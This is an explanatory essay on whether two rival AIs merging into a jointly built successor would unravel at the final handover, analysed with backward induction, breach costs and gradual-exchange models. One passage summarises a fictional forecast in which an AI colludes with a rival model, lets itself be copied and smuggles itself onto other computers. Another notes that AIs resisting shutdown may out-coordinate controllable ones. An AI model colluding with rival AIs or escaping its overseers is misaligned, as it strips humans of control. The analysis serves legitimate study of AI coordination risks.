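# Does a merger of rival AIs have a decisive final step?

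## How two AIs could merge, and why the last step is thought to matter

In an AI merger, two AI systems with conflicting goals would stop competing and together build a third AI, the successor, which would pursue a weighted average of their goals. They would hand over to it everything they control, including computers, money, factories, weapons and data, and then shut down. Nobody has carried out such a merger. It interests theorists of cooperation between advanced AIs because it would spare the rivals both a war and the permanent policing that a treaty needs.

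To merge, each AI must at some point give up its means of backing out. A standard doubt is that once one has surrendered its weapons, the other may do better by keeping its own. If both can see that moment coming, neither has much reason to start.

### Trading and merging

The proposal goes back at least to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI. Dai, a computer engineer, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm have interests of their own.

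Two AIs face the same choice, but in Dai's view merging suits them much better, because a successor built to pursue the joint goal has no private interests. Each original AI has to check once, during construction, that the successor will optimise what the parties agreed on. After that, no supervision is needed. Dai thought this check much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. A rival can send over one program and run another, but it has far less opportunity to deceive when both sides build a new machine in full view of each other.

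Even an easier check can still be hard. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy version, in which a program must decide which other programs to accept as its successor. A program counts as good if it answers a simple question correctly and accepts only successors that are good in the same sense. Under the obvious rule, a program accepts only successors it can prove are good. It then rejects even an exact copy of itself, because the proof would require a formal system to prove its own soundness, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. A subtler rule avoids this problem in the toy case. Real successors would be far more complicated, so Dai's single check is a large assumption, though it is taken as given in the argument about the last step.

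Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, over and over, until only one agent was left, which theorists call a singleton. The same message also contains a worry that minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal might need a trusted third party to verify the rewriting. Once only two blocs remain, there is no third party. Two merging AIs face a similar problem during the handover, because no court has authority over them.

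### What the successor would pursue

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. If A and B have utility functions U_A and U_B, the successor maximises

U_S = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of A's goals. Dai noted that the parties' beliefs need combining too, so the successor also works from a weighted mixture of their prior probabilities.

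The two AIs set the weight by bargaining, and the bargain depends on what each could expect from a fight. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and both want the same 100 tons of steel. A war would waste 40 tons, leaving 60 for the winner, and A would win with probability 0.7. On average, fighting would get A 42 tons (0.7 × 60) and B 18. If they instead split the whole stock in proportion to their chances of winning, A gets 70 tons and B gets 30, so both are better off.

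Setting w to 0.7 does not produce that split. If each party counts tons, every ton of paperclips adds 0.7 to the successor's score and every ton of staples adds 0.3, so the successor makes only paperclips. One solution is for the parties to agree on a lottery that sets the weight to favour A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. On average, they then get their 70 and 30. The draw should come after the handover, because a party that has already lost expects nothing from the merger and has good reason to withdraw with what it still holds.

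This arithmetic doesn't fit present systems, because a large language model has no utility function written down inside it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, says that a developer today can write a document of goals and rules and train a model on it, but can't check whether the model has adopted them, only whether its behaviour so far fits. Engineers do "merge" models by combining their internal parameters, but no rivals surrender power to the new model that results. So the scenario concerns future systems. Its defenders reply that explicit utility functions are convenient but not necessary, since two AIs could negotiate a compromise and build a successor around it without writing their own values as a formula. That seems right, but it makes the one-time check even harder, because each side must then recognise its share of the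 compromise in a successor whose values it can't read directly.

### Would AIs want to merge?

By *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai thought it likely that AIs would cooperate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, with merging as the main example. Dai worried about two consequences. First, AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, whereas the economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would rely on the same laws that protect human property. Second, an AI that lets humans switch it off or alter it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the more controllable AI at a disadvantage.

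Sceptics point out that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and will probably grow gradually. Some think AIs may even find coordination harder than humans do, because a program that can copy itself anywhere may break an agreement and escape punishment, whereas humans have bodies that make it difficult to hide.

More recent writing is divided on this. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a forecasting group, an American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then makes a deal with the Chinese model Deep-1. To keep either from defecting, the two form something like a corporate merger, a joint entity made of hundreds of thousands of instances of both, spread throughout the Chinese company's research operation. This is looser than Dai's proposal because no third AI takes over and both originals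 keep running, so neither has to shut down. The merger isn't final either, since within weeks the company freezes the Agent-4 copies and Agent-4 smuggles itself out to other computers. The scenario is evidence only of what some forecasters find plausible.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects rivalry to last longer. Millidge argues that diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and narrow gaps between competitors would stop any one AI from getting far ahead of the rest, and that coalitions would form against any AI that became too strong. This is mainly an argument against conquest by a single AI, and it leaves voluntary merger open. But in a world with many AIs, outsiders could punish a party that cheats on a merger, and the hardest case, two rivals with no higher authority, would be less common.

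### Why a promise is not enough

Rivals who agree on how a war would turn out still need a way to hold each other to a peaceful settlement. In an example from the debate over Dai's 2019 post, everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of a trillion dollars to each side. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same odds. But if A loses the roll, nothing prevents it from attacking anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. B might instead offer to surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it was in charge.

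A merger is supposed to close this gap by leaving no A around to take anything back. How it would get to that point was the subject of a short exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong in June 2017. One participant imagined four stages:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
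4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

According to this participant, neither side would have to prove that it was rational or honest, because the parties could arrange the process so that any deviation helped the other side. Another participant, probably Alexey Turchin, replied that a simultaneous shutdown invites cheating. Turchin took part in the discussion and later wrote about the hazards an AI faces when it creates its own replacement, in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018). The objector added, from experience in business, that almost every deal includes some cheating and that the cheating is new every time. The first participant answered that an AI could devise a very secure procedure and that humans needn't work it out. That may be true, but it expresses confidence without answering the objection.

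In a better proposal from these debates, the parties could program the successor to pursue the joint goal only if both transfer their assets. If only A does, the successor acts exactly as A would, and if only B does, it acts exactly as B would. A can then safely go first, because if B holds back, A's assets still serve A's goals and the two remain rivals, with nothing gained by B. The design's weakness is that it treats the transfer as a yes-or-no event that the successor can observe, so it doesn't cover a party that hands over nine tenths of its assets and hides the rest. It also assumes that the successor is already running and can defend A's assets as well as A did.

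### Reasoning backwards from the end

The objection to the shutdown is more than a minor one because backward induction, a method from game theory, extends it to the whole deal. Game theorists start at the last move of a game and work out what the player there would do. They then take that choice as fixed and do the same for the move before it, and so on back to the first move.

An increment is the amount of resources or authority that a party hands over in one step. A party commits a breach when it breaks off the merger and uses whatever it holds at that moment for itself. Its disagreement payoff is what it can expect if it breaches now, and its continuation value is what it can expect if it keeps to the schedule. The temptation is the disagreement payoff minus the continuation value, and a party gains by breaching when the temptation is positive.

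Two AIs, A and B, might merge in three steps. A hands over half its assets, then B hands over all of its assets, and then A hands over the rest. A completed merger is worth 5 to each. If A refuses at step 1, the rivalry continues and each gets 2. If B breaks off at step 2, B gets 4 and A, which has lost half its assets, gets 1. If A breaks off at step 3, B is defenceless, so A gets 6 and B gets 1.

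| Step | Who moves | Mover's disagreement payoff | Mover's continuation value | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The table starts with the last step because the reasoning does. At step 3, A gets 6 by breaking off and 5 by finishing the merger, so A breaks off. B can work this out in advance. B would prefer the 5 from a finished merger to the 4 from breaking off at step 2, but going on would leave B with 1 because A would break off at step 3. So B breaks off at step 2. A foresees this too, and going on at step 1 would leave A with 1 instead of 2, so A never hands over anything. Both end up with 2 when they could each have had 5. This collapse from the last step back to the first is called unravelling.

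The whole result depends on A's payoff from a breach at step 3. If that payoff falls from 6 to 4, A prefers to finish. B then expects 5 from going on and only 4 from breaking off, so it hands over its assets at step 2. A therefore expects 5 instead of 2 from making the first transfer, and makes it. Neither AI has become more trustworthy, but steps 1 and 2 are now safe because their only danger came from A's incentive to breach at step 3.

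An earlier step can also prevent the merger. Suppose A's payoff from a breach at step 3 is still the harmless 4, but B could get 6 by breaking off at step 2, perhaps because A's first transfer included its defences. A would complete the final step if the merger got that far, but it expects B to break off at step 2, so it refuses at step 1. Making the shutdown perfectly safe would not change this outcome.

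A decisive step is one at which some party's temptation is positive, or at which its disagreement payoff jumps however small the increment. Must every merger contain one, and if so, is it the last step? The 2017 sketch has the parties transfer their resources gradually, which may avoid a decisive step. A did so well at step 3 because it still had half its assets when B had none. If the two took turns transferring one per cent at a time, neither would ever be far ahead, and the gain from breaking off might stay below the value of finishing at every step. But control might not follow resources so evenly, and the transfer of one particular per cent might shift most of the power.

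## What makes a last move worth cheating on

Two AIs that hand over their assets one per cent at a time expose little in any one transfer, so one might expect the deal to hold. But the unravelling argument works for small temptations as well as for large ones. It rests on five premises:

1. The merger has a finite number of steps.
2. Both parties know which step is last, each knows that the other knows, and so on without limit.
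3. At the last step, some party gains by a breach.
4. A party honours each earlier step only for the sake of later ones.
5. Nobody outside the deal enforces it.

Game theorists know the argument best from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each player scores higher by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both betray. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, analyzes a 20-round game. Both players betray in round 20 because their choices can't affect any later round, and by backward induction they betray in every earlier round too.

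Reputation doesn't preserve cooperation either. Suppose a chain store has shops in 20 towns and wants to scare off competitors by starting a price war with the first one that appears. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, so in the last town, where there is no one left to scare off, it will share. The competitor in the 19th town can work out that the chain will share there too, since a price war wouldn't deter the last competitor. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so a reputation for fighting doesn't deter anyone. Economists call this the chain store paradox because most people expect a real chain to fight.

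A merger differs from both games because the parties can design its last step to be unlike the others. Every round of the prisoner's dilemma is the same, so if betrayal benefits a player in one round, it also does in the last. Each step of a merger changes what the parties hold, so whether a breach at the end benefits a party depends on the particular merger.

### Dropping a premise

If the schedule has no last step, the induction has nowhere to start, though a merger that never finishes has problems of its own.

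The premise about knowledge fails easily. A might know that there are 20 steps without being sure that B knows that A knows it. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small gap of this sort makes cooperation possible in a finite game. But uncertainty about the end date isn't always enough. Rasmusen points out that if everyone knows the game must end before some fixed date, it still behaves like a finite game.

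Without the third premise, the parties complete the last step. But the deal can still fail if a party gains from breaching at an earlier step, as in the three-step merger.

The fourth premise fails if a party has a separate reason to make a transfer. The successor might run A's factories so much better than A does that A would gain from handing them over even if everyone expected the later transfers to fail. A party might also simply keep its word. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows how a player's uncertainty about the other's options, motives or behaviour can be enough to explain cooperation. If B might be honest, A has a reason to continue, and a selfish B has a reason to appear honest until near the end. Two AIs that inspect each other closely before merging could remove some of the uncertainty that supports this cooperation.

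People usually solve this problem with outside enforcement. In online trade, an escrow company can hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive. *eMediator*, Sandholm's paper on an experimental trading server, puts the typical fee in the late 1990s at about 5 per cent of the price. Two AI blocs that together control everything have no outside party to play this role.

The parties might instead try to bind themselves in advance. Rasmusen considers players who commit to a strategy for the whole game before it starts. If both commit at the same moment, they still betray each other in every round. If one commits first, they can do better. The first player promises to cooperate until the second betrays, and the second then commits to cooperating until the last round and betraying there. The first player accepts this because planning to betray sooner would only lead the second to do the same.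 In a 20-round game, cooperation therefore lasts for 19 rounds and then fails. Two merging AIs could accept that result only if very little was at stake in the last step.

### Small steps alone are not enough

A simple model shows what happens when the steps shrink. Two AIs, A and B, take turns handing their assets to the successor. Each makes n equal transfers, and B makes the last one. A party loses from each transfer it makes, because the successor will use the assets partly for the rival's goals. These losses total G = 100 for each party over the whole merger, and a party would avoid them all by handing over nothing. Each party gains 150 from the other's transfers, so a completed merger leaves both 50 better off than no merger. For now, suppose that neither party can take back what it has handed over.

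If A and B are each to make 100 transfers, each transfer lowers its maker's payoff by 1. Before B's last transfer, B has already received everything it will get from A, so it can gain 1 by withholding that transfer. Expecting this, A has no reason to make its own last transfer, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier transfer. The merger therefore fails, and both lose the 50 they could have had.

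Splitting the assets into a million transfers reduces the gain from cheating on the last one to 0.0001, but the merger still collapses because backward induction requires only that the gain be positive. A perfectly rational party would cheat to gain even 0.0001, and its rival knows it would.

Longer schedules make the argument more demanding in one respect. To reason back from step 200 to step 1, each party must be confident that the other is rational, that the other is confident of this in turn, and so on through about 200 layers. People don't reason like this, but advanced AIs might, so it would be risky for a merger to depend on their failing to do so.

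### A fixed cost of breaking off

Suppose now that breaking off costs the party that does it a fixed amount c, however little it keeps back. It might have to untangle its systems from the rival's, or repair the damage from a short fight. At the last step, B saves G/n by keeping its increment and pays c for doing so. The temptation is

G/n − c

and the last step is safe once G/n is below c. With G = 100 and c = 2, that takes more than 50 transfers from each side.

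| Transfers by each party (n) | Saved by keeping the last increment (G/n) | Temptation (G/n − 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +98 | No merger |
| 10 | 10 | +8 | No merger |
| 49 | 2.04 | +0.04 | No merger |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | B is indifferent |
| 51 | 1.96 | −0.04 | Merger completed |
| 100 | 1 | −1 | Merger completed |

The earlier steps are safer than the last one because a party that breaks off early also loses the transfers still to come. In the schedule with 51 transfers each, if B breaks off one turn before its last, it keeps two increments, worth 3.92. It loses 2 by breaking off, and it also loses A's final transfer, which would have been worth 2.94 to B. The temptation is therefore −1.02, compared with −0.04 on B's last turn.

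With 49 transfers, a temptation of 0.04 to cheat at the last step prevents a merger worth 50 to each party. If each side makes two more transfers, the merger goes through. Smaller steps therefore help, but only if cheating also brings a loss that doesn't shrink with the steps.

It isn't obvious where such a penalty for cheating would come from in a merger of two AIs. Human traders often hold back from cheating because they need their reputation for the next deal. If only two blocs exist and one is about to absorb the other, there is no next deal. The penalty would have to be physical, such as equipment lost in a fight or the risk that the breach fails. It would also have to last until the final step, when the rival has almost nothing left to fight with. A value of 2 is an assumption, because nobody has estimated the real figure for any merger of this kind.

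### Parties that ignore small gains

Small stakes also make a difference if we suppose that the parties don't bother with tiny gains. The economist Roy Radner developed this idea in the 1980s using epsilon-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. An ordinary equilibrium is the case where ε is zero.

In the merger model without a fixed cost, a party that cheats on a rival who cooperates throughout gains at most one increment, G/n. If both parties ignore gains of up to 2, 50 transfers each are enough to make the completed merger an epsilon-equilibrium.

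This resembles the result with c = 2 but is weaker. Subtracting a fixed amount from the value of a breach means that reasoning backwards from the last step leads only to a completed merger. Tolerance for small losses allows other outcomes. If each AI expects the other to refuse, refusing is still a best reply, so a merger that never starts is also an epsilon-equilibrium. The AIs would need some further reason to expect each other to cooperate.

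It is also unclear why a powerful AI would overlook a gain it could easily take. People ignore small sums because noticing and pursuing them takes effort. A machine that calculates with little effort and acts precisely might have a much smaller ε. If it ignored only gains of up to 0.01, each side would have to make 10,000 transfers.

It also matters when the gain is measured. Radner's test measures it from the start of the game, whereas Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, measure it at the point where the player would deviate. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a payoff loses a tenth of its weight for each step the AI must wait. A breach at step 51 that brings in 20 is worth only about 0.1 when seen from step 1, well within a tolerance of 2, but it is worth the full 20 at step 51. An AI that is free to change its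 mind will decide at step 51, so the second, stricter test is the right one for a merger.

### When a delivery schedule is safe

Computer scientists met the same problem in trade between software agents. A program can receive goods and then delete itself without paying, and the seller may never learn who was behind it. Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, developed a method that needs neither courts nor escrow. The parties divide the exchange into chunks and take turns delivering them. Sandholm calls a sequence of deliveries safe if, at every step, each party would rather continue for the remaining profit than vanish with what it has received. In a merger, a sequence is safe if neither party's temptation is positive at any step.

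Suppose a seller has ten files. Each costs the seller 8 to produce and is worth 12 to the buyer, and they agree on a price of 10 per file, or 100 in total. The seller can safely send one file before the buyer pays anything, because the other nine are worth 108 to the buyer, who would rather pay the 100 than lose them. Sending two files first would be a mistake, because the remaining eight are worth only 96 and the buyer would do better to leave without paying.

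The parties have less reason to honor an exchange as it nears its end. Once the last file has arrived, the buyer has no reason to pay what it still owes, and if the buyer has already paid in full, the seller has no reason to send that file. One side must always make the final delivery and get nothing in return, which it will do only if it would lose more by breaching. So in *eMediator*'s planning tool, each trader states how much profit it would give up to protect its reputation, a figure that plays the same role as c.

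Only the last delivery has to be smaller than c. Earlier ones can be much larger, because a party that stops early loses everything the rival has yet to hand over. In the merger model, a party will continue as long as what it could keep is worth less than c plus the value to it of those remaining deliveries. The schedule below, with G = 100 and c = 2, meets this condition at every step.

| Step | Who transfers | Amount | What the party keeps if it breaks off | What breaking off costs it |
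|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 9 | 100 | 152 |
| 2 | A | 40 | 100 | 138.5 |
| 3 | B | 52 | 91 | 92 |
| 4 | A | 35 | 60 | 60.5 |
| 5 | B | 23 | 39 | 39.5 |
| 6 | A | 15 | 25 | 26 |
| 7 | B | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| 8 | A | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | B | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | A | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 11 | B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Eleven transfers are now enough, where equal transfers would take 102. B hands over more than half of its assets in a single step, which is safe because A still has 60 to deliver, worth 90 to B. But the margins are thin. At step 4, A would gain by breaking off if it valued B's remaining assets just 1 per cent less than the schedule assumes. A real schedule would need smaller transfers to allow for such errors.

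Using fewer transfers matters because each one takes work. In *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, Sandholm and Wang include the cost of making transfers among the factors that determine whether a safe exchange is possible. Suppose each transfer costs the party making it an extra 0.5 in handling. A party that skips its last transfer also saves this 0.5, so the equal schedule needs 67 transfers from each side instead of 51. Handling then takes 33.5 of the 50 that each party hoped to gain. If handling costs 1 per transfer, an equal schedule needs more than 100 transfers from each side and costs more than the merger is worth.

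Sandholm recommends the method for things that are easy to divide, such as information and computing services. AIs own a lot of both. But a party that hands over a copy of its data still has the original, so the transfer gives up nothing unless the rival can confirm that the original is gone. Assets can also depend on one another, as chips depend on a power supply. A fast algorithm can find a safe order, if one exists, when the value of each chunk is independent of the others, but if the values are interdependent, the search quickly becomes impractical as the number of chunks grows.

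### What a party could seize

So far we have assumed that a party that breaks off keeps only what it has not yet handed over. This fairly describes the trade in files, because the seller can't take back a file once it has reached the buyer. The most that either party can steal is the next delivery.

In a merger, the assets go to a successor that may not yet be running or able to defend them. A party that breaks off might keep its next installment and also seize part of what both sides have already transferred. The "stake" at a given step may mean either that installment or everything the party could seize at that moment. Splitting the transfer into smaller installments reduces the stake only in the first sense.

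Suppose each side makes 100 equal transfers, each worth 1. Just before B's last transfer, the successor holds assets that were worth 199 to their original owners. If B could seize a twentieth of that value by breaking off, it would gain 9.95 on top of the 1 it keeps by not making the transfer. With a fixed cost of 2, its temptation would be 8.95 instead of −1. If each side instead made 1,000 transfers worth 0.1 each, the successor would hold 199.9 just before the end and B's temptation would still be about 8.1, so making ten times as many transfers would reduce it by less than 10%.

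The amount a party could seize grows with each transfer and peaks at the last one, when that party has no further deliveries to lose by cheating. To make the end safe, the parties must put the transferred assets out of each other's reach as they go, so that each transfer is irrevocable long before the merger is complete.

### An objection from 2009

In 2009, Dai returned to the idea of merging AIs in a post on LessWrong, and someone in the discussion suggested that the parties could transfer their resources visibly and gradually. Another participant doubted this would help. If the parties can remove the risk of losing any fraction of their assets, this participant argued, they can also safely transfer everything at once. If they can't, each still risks losing something to treachery. Dai's own solution was a successor that serves one party alone if the other fails to transfer its resources.

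The objection is correct when a party loses nothing by breaking off, since even the smallest increment is then worth keeping. It also holds when the loss is proportional to the amount at stake. If a party that keeps 100 loses 50, and a party that keeps 1 loses 0.5, each gains by cheating, and dividing the transfer into smaller steps doesn't remove the incentive.

The objection fails if cheating has a fixed cost. When c = 2, B would gain 98 by cheating on a single transfer of 100, but would lose 0.04 by cheating on the last of 51 equal transfers. A fraction of the assets is still at risk, since B could keep that last increment, but the parties don't need to remove every opportunity to cheat if they can make each one unprofitable.

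Gradual transfer also limits the damage if a party miscalculates. Under the equal schedule, a party whose rival cheats out of error or spite loses at most about 2, as long as the rival can't seize the assets already transferred. With a single transfer, it could lose 100.

The same participant pointed out that some assets can't be divided, such as privileges and obligations involving outsiders. An indivisible asset worth 10 would be too large for the last step if breaching would lose a party only 2, but it can be transferred earlier. In the schedule of eleven transfers, B safely hands over 52 in one piece at step 3, with A's remaining assets as security. An asset whose transfer lets one party seize everything else is harder to place, because that party could break off right after that step and gain far more than the asset itself is worth.

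## Splitting the transfer into ever smaller steps

The argument for splitting a transfer into small steps is much older than any discussion of merging AIs. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) imagined two donors who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Whoever is due to pay second could keep the money instead, so neither wants to pay first. If they split the gifts into many small ones, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one small gift.

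Slicing also changes why the donors would keep their word. In Schelling's view, many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the chance of later agreements. Two parties with only one deal to make have no later agreements to lose, but they can create some by dividing it into parts. Schelling also recommended settling a few minor matters first, for practice, so that each side can see that the other understands the value of trust.

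This fits two AIs about to merge, who will never deal with each other again. But splitting the transfer into small steps doesn't by itself stop the deal from unravelling, because whoever owes the last small transfer still gains by withholding it. Economists later modelled when gradual exchange can work despite this problem.

### Paying for a joint project

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied two partners who take turns paying towards a project until it is finished. The project is worth nothing to either of them before then, and neither can recover what it has paid. On the game's only equilibrium path, the partners may leave a project unfinished even though finishing it would have been worth the cost. According to Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, nobody contributes if neither partner would want to complete the project alone.

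The partners do better in what Admati and Perry call a subscription game, where pledges fall due only when together they cover the whole cost. Two AIs could copy this if they could lock the pledged assets out of reach of both until the last pledge came in. That amounts to escrow, and they have no outside party to provide it.

Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, considered a smaller commitment. A partner can't bind itself to a whole series of payments, but it can promise to complete the project once the remaining payment falls to a certain size. The promise benefits the partner who makes it, even though it looks generous. In a merger, it would address the step that causes the trouble, if an AI could make the promise binding.

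Marx and Matthews, in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), changed the payoffs so that every contribution brings some benefit immediately. In the two-player version that Lockwood and Thomas describe, each unit contributed takes 1 from the giver's payoff and adds λ to both players' payoffs, where λ is between 0.5 and 1. Contributing therefore leaves the giver worse off but raises the players' combined payoff. Each player may also receive a bonus b when the project is complete.

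Without the bonus, nobody contributes in the last round of a game with a fixed number of rounds, so nobody contributes in the earlier rounds either. The bonus can make the last contribution worth making. Suppose λ is 0.6 and b is 2. A player who completes the project with a contribution of x loses 0.4x and gains the bonus of 2, so the player comes out ahead with any final contribution below 5. The bonus works like the fixed cost of breaking off in the previous section, because a party that stops short loses the whole bonus however little it withholds. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), who tested the theory in the laboratory, trace the idea of contributing in rounds to Schelling.

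A merger might well have a bonus of this kind, because both AIs have to guard against each other until it is over and can then put those resources to better use. But the bonus has to go to the party that makes the last transfer. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which a player who completes its contribution causes a jump in the other player's payoff but not in its own. Each would get 1.5 per period if both finished, but neither ever does, however patient they are, and their payoffs get no higher than about 0.5.

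### Cooperation that can only rise

In Lockwood and Thomas's main model, two players simultaneously choose their levels of cooperation in each of infinitely many periods. A player's payoff falls with its own level and rises with the other's. Neither player can ever lower its level. Disarmament comes close to this, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

When cooperation is irreversible, a player can't cheat by taking back what it has given, but it can't punish its rival that way either. It can only refuse to increase its cooperation further. The players can't go straight to full cooperation, because neither would have anything left to withhold. Once they have begun to cooperate, the level of cooperation has to keep rising without ever reaching its limit. If it were due to stop rising at a known period, a player could skip the last increase and lose nothing.

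How close they get depends on the costs. Suppose a player loses a constant amount ℓ for each unit it contributes and gains a constant g for each unit the other contributes. If the discount factor δ is no higher than ℓ/g, they never cooperate at all. If it is higher, they can get as close to full cooperation as they like, and on the fastest path that is still safe, the share not yet transferred after t periods is

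aᵗ, where a = ℓ/(δ × g)

In the merger model of the previous section, each party loses 100 over the whole merger and gains 150, so ℓ/g is two thirds. With a discount factor of 0.95, a is about 0.70, and in every period each AI can hand over 30 per cent of what it still holds.

The outcome is worse if each further unit of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by more than the one before. In one of the paper's examples, a player's payoff is the other's level minus half the square of its own, and full cooperation is a level of 1. The players then approach a level equal to their discount factor, so if that is 0.8, they start at 0.4 and rise towards 0.8. Close to full cooperation, another unit from each brings them almost no joint gain, while a player who withholds its own unit still avoids nearly the full loss of payoff from contributing it. An AI might face losses like these if it handed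 over its least valued assets first. The merger would then stall with each party still holding a fifth of its resources at a discount factor of 0.8, or a hundredth at 0.99.

Lockwood and Thomas also report that letting players take back a small part of their contributions helps them cooperate. It makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes punishment harsher, and the harsher punishment matters more. Players who are patient enough can then reach full cooperation at once. The earlier conclusion that merging AIs must make their transfers irreversible concerns a different case. In this model each player can take back only part of its own contribution, but a party that robs the successor also takes what its rival put in, and may leave the rival with nothing to recover.

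### Halving what remains

The simplest endless schedule hands over half of what remains at every step. The first step leaves a half, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. After ten steps the untransferred share is 1/1024, just under 0.1 per cent, and after twenty it is less than one part in a million. The series has no last step from which backward induction could start.

That removes the proof that the merger must fail, but each transfer still has to be worth making. In the merger model with no fixed loss from breaking off, B could start by handing over 30 of its 100, and each party could then use each of its turns to hand over half of what it still holds.

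| Turn | Who transfers | Amount | What the party saves by breaking off | What it forfeits by breaking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 30 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | A | 50 | 100 | 105 |
| 3 | B | 35 | 70 | 75 |
| 4 | A | 25 | 50 | 52.5 |
| 5 | B | 17.5 | 35 | 37.5 |
| 6 | A | 12.5 | 25 | 26.25 |

From turn 2 onwards, every figure halves each time the same party has another turn. A would always forfeit 5 per cent more than it would save, and B about 7 per cent more. These percentages stay the same however small the amounts become, because the remaining transfers shrink at the same rate as the current one.

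The parties need some patience, because each gives first and receives later. A hands over 50 at turn 2 in return for B's 35 at turn 3, which is worth 52.5 to A. All later pairs of transfers have the same proportions. So A continues only if it values a gain one turn away at no less than 50/52.5 of the same gain now, a discount factor of about 0.95 per turn. That is easy to meet if turns take seconds, but it could be hard if each turn requires the parties to move and inspect factories.

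If the parties agreed to stop after ten transfers each and hand over everything left in one final round, the schedule would have a last step again. A would go last, still holding about 0.1 of its original 100, and that thousandth of its assets would be enough to make the merger unravel.

The endless schedule makes a merger possible but not certain, just as ignoring small gains does. The parties still have to agree on the schedule beforehand, and each has to believe that the other will follow it.

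### Investment in shrinking instalments

The same approach works when the two sides contribute different things. In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) consider a seller whose investment benefits a buyer. No court can verify the investment, and the buyer can enjoy the benefit without paying. If the buyer is supposed to pay only after the seller has invested everything, the buyer won't pay, so the seller won't invest.

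In their solution, the seller invests a little and the buyer repays exactly what it cost. They repeat this with no fixed end, though the relationship may break down after any instalment. The buyer pays because the seller would otherwise stop investing. An instalment can't be larger than the benefit the buyer still expects from later ones, or the buyer would take it without paying. As the total investment approaches its limit, that future benefit shrinks, so the instalments have to shrink too.

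In the paper's numerical example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer. The ideal investment is 1, which gives a net benefit of 1. The chance of a breakdown after each instalment is 10 per cent.

| Instalments completed | Total invested | Share of the best possible net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 91% |
| No end | approaches 0.81 | approaches 99% |

Allowing for breakdowns, the two achieve 90 per cent of the possible benefit on average. The average is this high because the early units of investment are worth the most, so a relationship that ends early has already produced most of its value. A merger would have the same protection only if the assets that gain most from joint control were transferred first.

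Pitchford and Snyder assume that observing and repaying an instalment costs nothing, but note that a known, fixed cost for each one would bring back unravelling. Suppose that each transfer in the halving schedule costs its maker an extra 0.5 in handling. A's seventh transfer, of 0.78, is worth 1.17 to B but costs A 1.28 with handling, so it would leave the two worse off overall. Only a limited number of transfers are therefore worth making. Both parties can work out which is the last, and the party due to make it has no reason to do so. A fixed cost of breaking off deters cheating, but this cost falls on the party that keeps its word.

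### The price of never finishing

If the schedule of transfers never ends, the merger is never completed. Martin and Schlag (2019), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, criticize Pitchford and Snyder's solution on these grounds, because the seller never delivers the whole good. With goods, the missing fraction soon becomes too small to matter. It may matter more in a merger, because the original AIs have to keep running to make the next transfer, so they never reach the stage where both shut down. The remaining thousandth of an AI's assets could also include a working copy of the AI.

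Physical assets also can't be halved forever. An AI with a million chips is down to about one after twenty halvings, and it can't usefully hand over half a chip. Computing time and money can be divided further, but they have smallest units too. Pitchford and Snyder warn that real investments may come in indivisible units. Any actual schedule therefore has a last step, and the parties would need another reason to complete it, such as a loss from breaking off or uncertainty about which step is last.

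Alternatively, the parties might ignore very small gains. Pitchford and Snyder note that a finite schedule can still work if the seller is willing to "hammer in the last nail for free". Martin and Schlag show how to design a schedule for parties who won't cheat to gain less than some small amount ε. Like Sandholm's plans for safe exchange, their method works back from the end. It finds the largest last transfer that a party would still make, then the largest one that could come before it.

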